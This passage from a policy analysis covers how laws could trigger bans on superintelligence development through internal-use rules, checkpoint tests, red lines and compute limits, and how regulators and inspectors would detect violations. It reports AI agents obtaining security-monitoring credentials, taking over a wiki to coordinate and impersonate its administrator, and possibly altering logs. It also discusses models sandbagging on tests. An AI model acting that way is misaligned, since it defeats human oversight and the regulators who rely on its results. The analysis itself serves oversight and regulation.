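The clause would have drawbacks. Some dangerous abilities show only when a model can reach the internet, so a sealed test may miss them, and the Agency would have to run the riskier tests itself or build a convincing imitation of the internet. Staff can't unlearn an idea they have read in a test transcript, and may later use it without copying anything. The clause would also forbid useful warnings like those that companies gave the government after finding weaknesses in internet cryptography while testing unreleased models, because such warnings go beyond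 assessing or correcting the model. The definition would need another exception for reporting dangers to the Agency, and perhaps for helping the affected organizations repair their systems.

Reinforcement learning is a harder problem because the model's output changes the same model. This counts as correcting the system, so the clause would let a developer keep training a superintelligent system for as long as it stayed isolated. If the developer called each successor a new version of the same system, the exception could cover the whole feedback loop. A drafter could limit the number of tests or the computation used for them, but the rule would then partly regulate training.

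### How a regulator would find out

A release leaves public evidence, but a company can begin internal use by changing a few permissions on its own servers, and outsiders cannot infer this from its products. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the overall pace of progress had barely changed. The acceleration becomes clear, he says, only when the comparison includes Anthropic's internal models. He also repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.

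The company's own reports are the easiest source of information to obtain, but their quality varies, as the two versions of Anthropic's August estimate showed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey about use of the model gave little evidence of the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed. A statute could require the company to report facts instead of opinions, such as the date the first employee outside the testing team gained access, how many people now have access, and how much computation the model uses.

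Stix and colleagues recommend that companies prepare a document on a system's abilities and safeguards before internal deployment, and share it with cleared staff and selected government agencies. Sharing it would give the regulator a date for the trigger and prevent the company from later claiming that internal use had begun by accident. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes a related scheme in which selected government bodies learn about early signs of dangerous abilities while the details stay secure. Under either scheme, the regulator would learn only what the company chose to report.

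Logs provide a check on those reports. They show who sent requests to a model, from which accounts and on which chips, and the company's software archive shows which code staff accepted. The law could require companies to keep these records for several years and presume internal use once a model had used more than a set amount of computation outside registered tests. An auditor could then compare the logged computation with the company's electricity and chip records. A company that ran a few copies for a few trusted researchers might stay below the limit, and a model with control over the company's computers could alter the logs. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for its security monitoring in July, so the records should go to a system that neither the staff nor the model can edit.

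Resident evaluators can see more than an auditor who reads logs. For METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, evaluators had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to private information about how the companies used them. Amodei wants evaluators to have access like that of employees, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists embedding them among the voluntary steps Anthropic has already taken.

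The work at Anthropic also shows how much these evaluators depend on the company's goodwill. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic could redact nonpublic information without METR's agreement, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the period, turned it down and disclosed it. A colleague reviewed that person's work. An evaluator who enforced a ban would need a legal right to access, the right to send the regulator an unredacted report, and a waiting period before taking a job at the company.

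If a company hides a system from its evaluators, the regulator may learn of it only from whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An ordinary engineer might be the first to notice that a new and much stronger model had begun answering requests, but might not be protected. A ban on internal use should protect anyone who works at the company, including contractors, and let them report directly to the regulator.

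Without such sources, the public may learn of a problem very late. Moody reports that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks, at one point impersonating its administrator. OpenAI appears to have known about this for months before the public did.

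## Writing a trigger at checkpoints during training

Drafters can make a test result the trigger for the ban. The developer saves a copy of the model at set points in training, testers measure what the copy can do, and the ban applies if the result exceeds a set limit. This bases the ban on evidence about the model itself, which does not exist when training starts, and the ban can apply months before staff begin using the model. The rule depends heavily on the quality of the tests.

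### From a saved copy to a stopped run

The law has to settle each step of the procedure:

1. It fixes how much training may pass between one test and the next.
2. At each test point the developer saves the weights and gives the examiner a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The examiner can then prove later which version the testers used.
3. The testers draw out as much of the model's ability as they can, a process called elicitation.
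4. They compare the result with a red line, a level of ability fixed in advance.
5. If the model has reached the line, a named person may stop the run.
6. The developer deals with the saved weights as the law directs.

Ordinary use reveals less than a model can do. Tests that make no effort to elicit a model's full abilities may significantly underestimate it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies. Better instructions, tools such as a web browser, more computation per question, some extra training and removing the model's refusals can all raise the score. OpenAI's policy treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what people might later get from the model.

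The red line has to be a precursor trait, because a positive test for superintelligence itself would come too late. It also has to be low enough to allow for what the tests miss. One common measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Suppose that legislators consider a model dangerous at 160 hours, about four working weeks. If ability can double before the next result arrives, and testers typically draw out only half of it, the line belongs at

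160 ÷ (2 × 2) = 40 hours.

Both factors are guesses, and a cautious guess would stop more harmless models.

Somebody then needs the authority to act on the result. OpenAI's staff let testing continue after the June 27 alert. Under the company's policy, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept remaining risks. A statute could let an on-site examiner order a short hold, which the regulator would have to confirm or lift within a fixed number of days. A mistaken hold costs money, but the developer can resume from the saved copy. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a week's hold wastes at most about $34 million of chip time, and less if the company uses the chips for other work.

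After a run stops, someone could still steal the saved weights or continue training them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force in 2025, provided for deleting weights that the company could not protect. But deletion destroys the evidence and may miss a copy, like the one OpenAI overlooked in July. Sealing the weights in storage that opens only with both the company's and the regulator's keys would preserve the evidence.

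The order also has to cover earlier checkpoints. If checkpoint 7 fails its test, anyone with checkpoint 6 and the training records could probably reproduce checkpoint 7 in weeks, even if checkpoint 6 passed. The law should therefore forbid further training from any checkpoint of the run.

### How far apart the tests should be

A drafter can space tests by computation or by the calendar. Rules that use computation usually refer to effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. A developer that doubles the operations and also finds a method that needs half as many for the same result raises effective compute fourfold.

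If a developer tests a model after each k-fold rise in effective compute, the model can have almost k times the effective compute of the last version tested. For example, a run that reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at a steady pace, with unchanged methods, passes 10²⁴ FLOP on the first day. Counting from that point with k = 4, the developer tests on days 4, 16 and 64, and the last 36 days pass without a test. With k = 1.5 the developer tests eleven times, but seven tests fall in the first 17 days, when the model is weakest, and the last two are 29 days apart.

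Calendar tests spread out more evenly. If a developer tests every s months while ability doubles every D months, ability grows between tests by a factor of

2^(s/D).

With a test every three months and a doubling every four, that is 2^(3/4), or about 1.7.

The right value of D keeps changing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. A speed-up of that size would cut a doubling time of 5.6 months to four and raise growth over three months from 1.45-fold to 1.7-fold. METR's main test can no longer give a precise current figure, because the best models are near the limit of what it can measure. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. The commentary *My picture of the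 present in AI* also describes the benchmark as mostly saturated. Enforcing a red line at 40 hours would require a new set of longer tasks.

METR's October estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before gives a rough substitute. If the same change applied to time horizons, a D of four months would become two. METR derived its estimate from an index of many tests, so the conversion is loose. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, also works through a doubling every month, which its author thinks unlikely. As a stress test, it shows how quickly a fixed interval can become useless:

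| Doubling time | Growth between tests three months apart | Longest interval that keeps growth to 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | About 10 weeks |
| 2 months | 2.8-fold | About 5 weeks |
| 1 month | 8-fold | About 18 days |

Testing also takes time. If results arrive t months after the developer saves the copy, and training continues meanwhile, growth before anyone can act is 2^((s+t)/D). When D is four months and the interval is three months, a month of testing raises that growth from 1.7-fold to twofold. A developer can avoid the extra growth by pausing the run until the result arrives, but this leaves its chips idle.

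A clause could limit how far training may run ahead of the last result:

> The developer must save and test the model after each doubling of effective compute, every 30 days, at the end of pretraining and of each stage of post-training, and before giving the model a new tool. Training may not continue for more than 14 days past a checkpoint unless the Agency has received that checkpoint's test results. If a result reaches the red line, the developer must stop the run and may not use, copy or further train any checkpoint from it without the Agency's written permission.

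If ability doubles every two months, it can grow about 1.65-fold over the 30-day interval and the 14-day allowance before training stops. This calculation assumes that ability is a single quantity that grows smoothly. An ability that appeared suddenly could go from harmless to dangerous between two tests at any practical spacing.

### What companies promised

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It promised to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months, whichever came sooner, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to pause if its models gained dangerous abilities before it had safeguards for them.

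The schedule later became looser. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would test models routinely but had to do a full assessment only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met that standard if its effective compute had risen fourfold on automated tests in risky fields, or if it had received six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic counted the improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure their effect. In six months, ability grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every four months, and eightfold if it doubles every two.

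TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the pledge to pause. The revised policy relies more on published risk reports and outside review. Supporters argue that one company's pause achieves little while its rivals carry on, and that the early promises were meant to lead to regulation, but little followed. Critics reply that a promise means little if the company can rewrite it when it becomes burdensome. Both arguments support a statute, because it can bind rivals at the same time and a company cannot amend it.

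METR made its comparison in December 2025, before that revision. Nine of the twelve policies covered the timing of tests, and eight had conditions for halting development. The wording varied a good deal:

| Company | When it tests | When it halts development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Routinely, with a full assessment after a fourfold rise or six months of improvements | When a model in training matches one that needs stronger security, until that security is in place |
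| OpenAI | Before deployment, or at a checkpoint it selects if it forecasts severe risk during development | At a "Critical" ability, until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Before and after deployment, for example when a pretraining or post-training run ends | When it judges the risk of further development unacceptable |
| Meta | At a first checkpoint, and further if the results warrant it | At a critical risk that it cannot reduce |
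| Microsoft | During and after pretraining, before deployment, and at least every six months | When it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce |
| Naver | Every quarter, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | No condition |
| Amazon | During training and before deployment | No condition |

Most of these companies would stop only if they judged their own safeguards inadequate, whereas a ban would require them to stop at the red line regardless of safeguards. A ban should also avoid a shortcut used by G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. Under its policy, G42 presumes a model safe if it scores lower on relevant public tests than another company's model that is clearly below the threshold. Two models with similar public scores can differ in abilities that those tests do not cover.

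The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily, comes closer to a checkpoint rule. Signatories run light tests at "trigger points" based on factors such as time, training compute, stage of development or the tools a model can use. They also agree to continue development only while the risks are acceptable. But they choose the trigger points, and the first full assessment can wait until just before the model goes on the market. After that, signatories must repeat it if they have reason to think their case for accepting the risks no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. California's SB 53 lets companies decide when to test during training.

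### The SAFE AI Act

The strongest American proposal for testing inside companies is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, which Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy announced in November 2026. The bill would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

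Hashim and colleagues report that, under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Those tests would come at the end of training or after it. CAISI, the testing body in the Commerce Department, could act earlier by making companies specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

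To enforce a limit on growth in ability, CAISI would have to measure at least two versions of a model, which would lead it to test checkpoints. Suppose the limit were 1.5-fold growth in three months. A company whose models doubled in ability every four months would exceed it, with 1.7-fold growth. That is only about 12 percent over the limit, and elicitation can easily change a score by more than that. CAISI would need generous margins, or would have to limit inputs such as chips. Limits on inputs are easier to check but don't account for improvements in method.

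The delay in the draft is a larger weakness. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If ability doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time. That is too long an extrapolation to rely on heavily, but even at a much slower pace, the evaluators would be testing very different models from those the sponsors had in mind.

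### Perplexity as a yardstick

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested a measure from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published the company's own figures for it.

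Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Suppose it gave the next three words that actually appeared probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model was on average as unsure as a person choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave the same words 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5. For N words,

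perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Pretraining loss, the number developers usually watch, is the logarithm of perplexity, so a limit on one is a limit on the other.

This measure has two advantages for a checkpoint rule. A developer can calculate it throughout pretraining without giving the model tools or removing its refusals. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of operations misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers it to compute alone for that reason, but is not sure it is the right metric. Pachocki accepted that publishing the numbers gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

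Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the measured loss by changing what they train on or how they format the evaluation. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

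Kaplan's figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, make the first drawback plain. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
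| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A law that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, a much stronger model. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the loss curves but not the loss values. A regulator would need to measure every company's models with the same program on the same secret set of texts.

Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general ability, skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination is a better basis for a red line than loss. Loss would be more useful for deciding when to test, since a drop in loss is an early, easily measured sign that a model has become stronger. After pretraining, the rule would need another signal, such as the number of days spent on reinforcement learning.

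### Tests that miss what a model can do

All of this assumes that the tests work. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that evaluators have no agreed methods for testing some of the abilities that matter most, including recursive self-improvement, loss of control, and even cyberattacks and biological weapons. The institute was criticizing OpenAI's proposal for federal testing, under which CAISI would develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it was testing.

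A safety margin in the red line helps when a test is imprecise. Where no adequate test exists, the law can require development to stop. Magic, a small AI company, similarly promised in its policy that once its models passed a set coding score, it would halt further development until its tests for dangerous abilities were ready. A government that adopted this rule would have to pay for the tests promptly, or its delay would effectively ban every model above the score.

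A model might also recognize a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The EU's Code asks signatories to use the best available techniques against it, including fine-tuning. If testers train a copy of the model on similar tasks and reward success, holding back should earn less reward, so the training will tend to bring the ability out. A model that understood the purpose of the training might still resist it. Testers can also compare the model's test results with its ordinary work, and compare checkpoints with one another. The examiner should investigate if a model gets better at programming from one checkpoint to the next while its hacking score falls, or if a score is far below what the pretraining loss predicts.

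A model's abilities can also grow after its last test. The jump in ability from GPT-4o to o3 came with almost no change in pretraining loss, and a model can gain abilities from new tools, better instructions or more computation per answer without any change to its weights. A test at the end of training therefore goes out of date as soon as somebody finds a better way to use the model. Several companies plan for this. Microsoft repeats its first screening at least every six months, and Amazon tests again before major updates. OpenAI's policy covers changes such as releasing weights or allowing outsiders to fine-tune a model.

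The clause above covers new tools and each stage of post-training, but it may not cover outside discoveries, which can happen without the developer doing anything. A drafter can also require a test every few months for as long as the company keeps the model. Testers should also try the model with the tools it is likely to have a year later, though they can only guess what those will be.

### When developers mark their own work

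A developer that tests its own model has a financial incentive to find it just below the threshold. Even an honest company decides how long its testers spend on elicitation, which checkpoint they receive and which results outsiders see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, so METR could examine the report's reasoning more closely than any reader could.

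The usual reply is to bring in outsiders. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company's embedded evaluators will come from several organizations. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as the share of research that AI performs. Hashim and colleagues write that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Two of the three main bills in Congress, the MONITOR and FRONTIER acts, would rely on independent verification organizations, while the SAFE AI Act would use government staff.

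An auditor hired by a company may want to keep the client. Government evaluators don't have that problem, but they know less about the model than the people who trained it and may draw out less of its ability. It would make sense for the regulator to choose the tasks and keep them secret, and for the developer's engineers to help draw out the model's abilities with the examiner present. The examiners could still tell the public what evidence they had to leave out. In its October assessment, for example, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions.

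The regulator can also check a developer's tests by later retesting saved checkpoints with better methods and comparing the results with the original scores. If the gap is too large for progress in testing to explain, the regulator can demand the records of the first test and penalize the developer if it deliberately made that test weak. The developer would have to keep every tested checkpoint for some years, which would give a thief more files to steal.

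## Writing a trigger at the start of training

A rule that applies at the start of a training run cannot rely on tests of the model, so nearly every proposal uses compute, the number of operations the run will need. The developer has to estimate this number in advance to reserve chips and set a budget.

### Counting the operations

The sum has four factors:

total FLOP = chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds.

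Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves. It falls below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At 30 percent utilization, 1,000 such chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes about nine hours.

| Chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
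|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 days | 13 months | 106 years |
| 1,000 | 9 hours | 39 days | 11 years |
| 100,000 | 6 minutes | 9 hours | 39 days |

Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in a reasonable time takes tens of thousands of chips, and a site that size is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues note that one H100 chip draws about as much power as an average American home, and they think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of around 10,000 chips.

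An inspector who sees the training plan can also check the developer's figure from the size of the model and its data. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for every parameter and every token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is close to the published estimate of 3 × 10²⁴.

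The law still has to define an operation, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 11.7 days instead of 39, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization. Their treaty counts either the actual operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is larger, so a developer could not lower the total by changing the number format.

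### Two American rules that applied before training

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Companies had to tell the federal government about any current or planned training run that would use more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, presumably because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. The order did not let the government stop a run. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

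SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to protect a model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol before they began training it, though they would not have needed the state's permission to start. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, as well as versions of those models further trained with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million.

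The cost condition would have weakened the bill over time. At 30 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $185 million. If the price halved, the same run would cost about $93 million and the bill would no longer cover it. Newsom objected to using size and cost at all. He argued that a small, specialized model could be as dangerous as a large one and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

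In Europe, a developer may still have to notify the Commission before it starts a run above 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The limits in MIRI's treaty

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 goes further than the American rules because it prohibits some training runs altogether. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) contains the same three limits, and the version published in conference proceedings in July includes the two main ones.

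| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report and written approval before the start, then monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

For a run in the middle band, the country where it takes place must give the treaty's technical body all the training code, access to all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be physically present and approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Once training starts, the technical body can ask for checkpoints and pause the run if the checkpoints show worrying abilities.

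*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier draft published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said that a run counted as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend the deadline. Under the later version, a run cannot start until the inspectors have approved it. That suits a rule meant to prevent an irreversible mistake, but it also lets either government block a harmless run in a third country by not answering.

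The approval requirement lets inspectors prove a violation before a run passes the ban's limit. A run that will eventually use 10²⁵ FLOP is still under that limit on its first day, but the developer must report any run above 10²² FLOP before starting it. An inspector who found 1,000 chips training an undeclared model could therefore prove a violation after about nine hours. The treaty also presumes that anyone who develops AI without permission and in breach of the limits is trying to create superintelligence. Governments would not have to prove intent, whereas a prosecutor bringing an attempt case under the Sanders bill would.

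The treaty limits post-training separately because many strong models already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from using those copies, but they can try to prevent large modifications. The treaty therefore treats any further training of a model older than the treaty as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek made from it, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. These figures are rounded, but they suggest that the post-training used several times the treaty's limit.

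Scher and colleagues set the limits for each run, and their draft articles on training do not say that successive runs on the same model add up. A developer could give an old model a hundred runs of just under 10²² FLOP each, for a total of nearly 10²⁴, and argue that none of them needed approval. A drafter could prevent this by counting for each model:

> No person may begin or continue training that is likely to bring a model's total above 10²⁴ FLOP. The total includes every stage of training, the training of any model the developer started from, and the computation used to generate training data. A model that existed before this law may receive up to 10²³ FLOP of further training in all. No person may begin training that is likely to bring a model's total above 10²² FLOP without the Agency's written approval.

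The allowance for older models would let a hospital adapt an existing chatbot, but the hospital would have to keep a record of all earlier training. If several groups modified the same downloaded model in turn, each would need the previous group's records to know how much of the allowance remained.

### Why the number is so low

The drafters would have preferred to limit models' abilities directly, if anyone could measure them before training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers can predict how pretraining loss falls as they add compute, but can't reliably predict which practical abilities will follow. The loss predictions also assume that methods and data stay the same, and both have changed.

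MIRI compares choosing a limit without knowing where the danger begins to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible choice is to brake hard. It also thought the best models of 2025 might be close to some dangerous abilities, especially automated AI research, although it did not consider them dangerous yet. The drafters expected the treaty to take effect in one or two years, by which time better methods would let a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produce a more capable model.

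A higher limit would be easier to enforce, because 100,000 chips are much easier to notice than 1,000. The lower limit, for monitoring, had to be high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. MIRI acknowledges that the numbers are a gamble, because 10²⁴ FLOP might already be enough to train a superintelligent AI. A run of that size would cost about a million dollars, which thousands of organizations could afford.

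Other proposals set different thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one by Bilge that would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP and sets a further threshold at 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would reserve runs above 10²⁴ for a multinational consortium. Cass-Beggs and others define their thresholds by risk instead of FLOP, and would prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. The highest FLOP threshold is 250 times the lowest, partly because the thresholds serve different purposes (one for joint development can be lower than one for a complete halt), but also because there is little evidence for any particular figure.

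### Restricting research and finding the chips

A limit on operations does not address better methods, so the treaty also restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI, cut the computation needed to train it, allow training to be spread across unmonitored sites, or produce more efficient AI chips. The technical body would either monitor or ban such research, and governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

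This part of the treaty applies even before training starts. A researcher could break it by publishing a paper, without using any chips. Scher and colleagues cite the American law on nuclear secrets, which restricts some information from the moment anyone creates it, but accept that the courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional. An American statute restricting AI research would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

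To enforce the research rules, governments would interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in some organizations. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That reasoning looks weaker now that AI systems do some of the research. In 2025 the drafters did not think it was obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence through their own work. By August 2026 AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research with little supervision, and interviewers cannot account for that work by tracking people.

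Inspectors would verify the training limits by monitoring the chips. Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. There, inspectors could measure power use, watch with tamper-proof cameras and rerun declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, its operator would have to switch off the chips.

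In an appendix to their paper, Scher and colleagues also sketch a schedule for finding clusters, based on the time each would need to reach the banned level. Inspectors would find the largest within days, but the smallest could take them much longer than the treaty's 120 days:

| Size of cluster | Deadline for registering it | Time it needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
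| 1,000 H100s | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 H100s | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 H100s | Year 2 | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues expect that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, so governments may not find each one before it can finish a prohibited run. At their price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, someone could buy 100 for roughly $3 million, hide them and cross the training limit in four months. The post-training limit is even easier to break secretly. Sixteen chips, few enough to stay outside monitoring, would reach that limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, and the violator could start from the strongest model published before the treaty.

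The drafters expect governments to adopt all this in stages. The United States and China would first track chips and promise not to use AI for certain attacks. They would then exchange information about their most important systems and notify each other of major training runs. Tests of the verification methods and negotiations on binding limits would follow, and the prohibition would take effect only after that. The early stages would still give each government some practice in identifying a large run before it starts.

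### Better methods weaken a fixed number

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling as developers find better algorithms and data. A paper by Ho and colleagues estimated a threefold fall each year from 2012 to 2023, based on pretraining alone. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects other estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year, including one by Amodei. Epoch AI's more recent *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a fall of about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

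MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found an even steeper fall. For each of several scores on a general index of ability, it measured how quickly the least training compute used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was a factor of 16 a year, and the weighted average was about 60. Results for individual scores ranged from about 2 to about 30,000, so the method is noisy. A commenter on the full version of the post objected that two inefficient models had driven the result, but when the author removed them the median was still 16 and the average was 44. The commenter accepted that the objection was wrong, and predicted a fall by a factor of about 13 over the next year for one level of ability. The author expects a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

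These rates make a large difference to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what 10²⁶ does now | Limit after two years that allows the same ability as 10²⁴ now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 4.2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 2 | 10²² FLOP |
| 20 times (MIRI) | 1.5 | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |

If progress were tenfold a year, two years of it would lower the ban's limit to the level at which monitoring now begins under the treaty. At twentyfold a year, the ban would cover training runs that 16 chips could finish in about two days, and inspectors would have to watch small businesses and university laboratories.

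The treaty's numbers have not changed since November 2025. If the 20-fold rate is right, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today could produce a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP then. MIRI did not consider models of that strength dangerous, so there may still be a safety margin, but it is much smaller than when the drafters chose the number.

This arithmetic probably overstates the danger for a ban on superintelligence. The MIRI analysis measures how cheaply developers can match an ability that someone has already reached, partly by training on the stronger model's outputs and learning how its makers built it. A developer trying to create the first superintelligent system would have no stronger model to copy. The author at Epoch AI also discusses evidence that some improvements in method save more compute in larger runs. If so, a cap on the size of runs would also limit how much developers gain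 from better methods.

A drafter also needs to provide for lowering the FLOP limit over time. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The technical body would also test models from approved runs to learn how much ability a given number of FLOP now produces. A national law could let its regulator use similar tests to lower the limit every six months without waiting for the legislature. If the treaty's research restrictions worked, they would slow the decline in the compute needed for a given ability, but only after the treaty took effect.

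### Abilities that the count misses

A developer can also make a model more capable through computation that the rule does not count. Distillation, for example, trains a new model on an older model's outputs. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's ability and used 3 percent of the compute. MIRI's treaty defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so generating the text that the new model learns from would not count. Inspectors would see that text in any run above 10²² FLOP and could refuse approval, but they would not review smaller runs.

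Post-training can add a lot of ability for little compute. On some tests, models trained to reason step by step have performed as well as ordinary models of similar scale that used ten times the training compute. A rule therefore needs a separate, lower limit for post-training, although nobody knows whether 10²³ FLOP is low enough.

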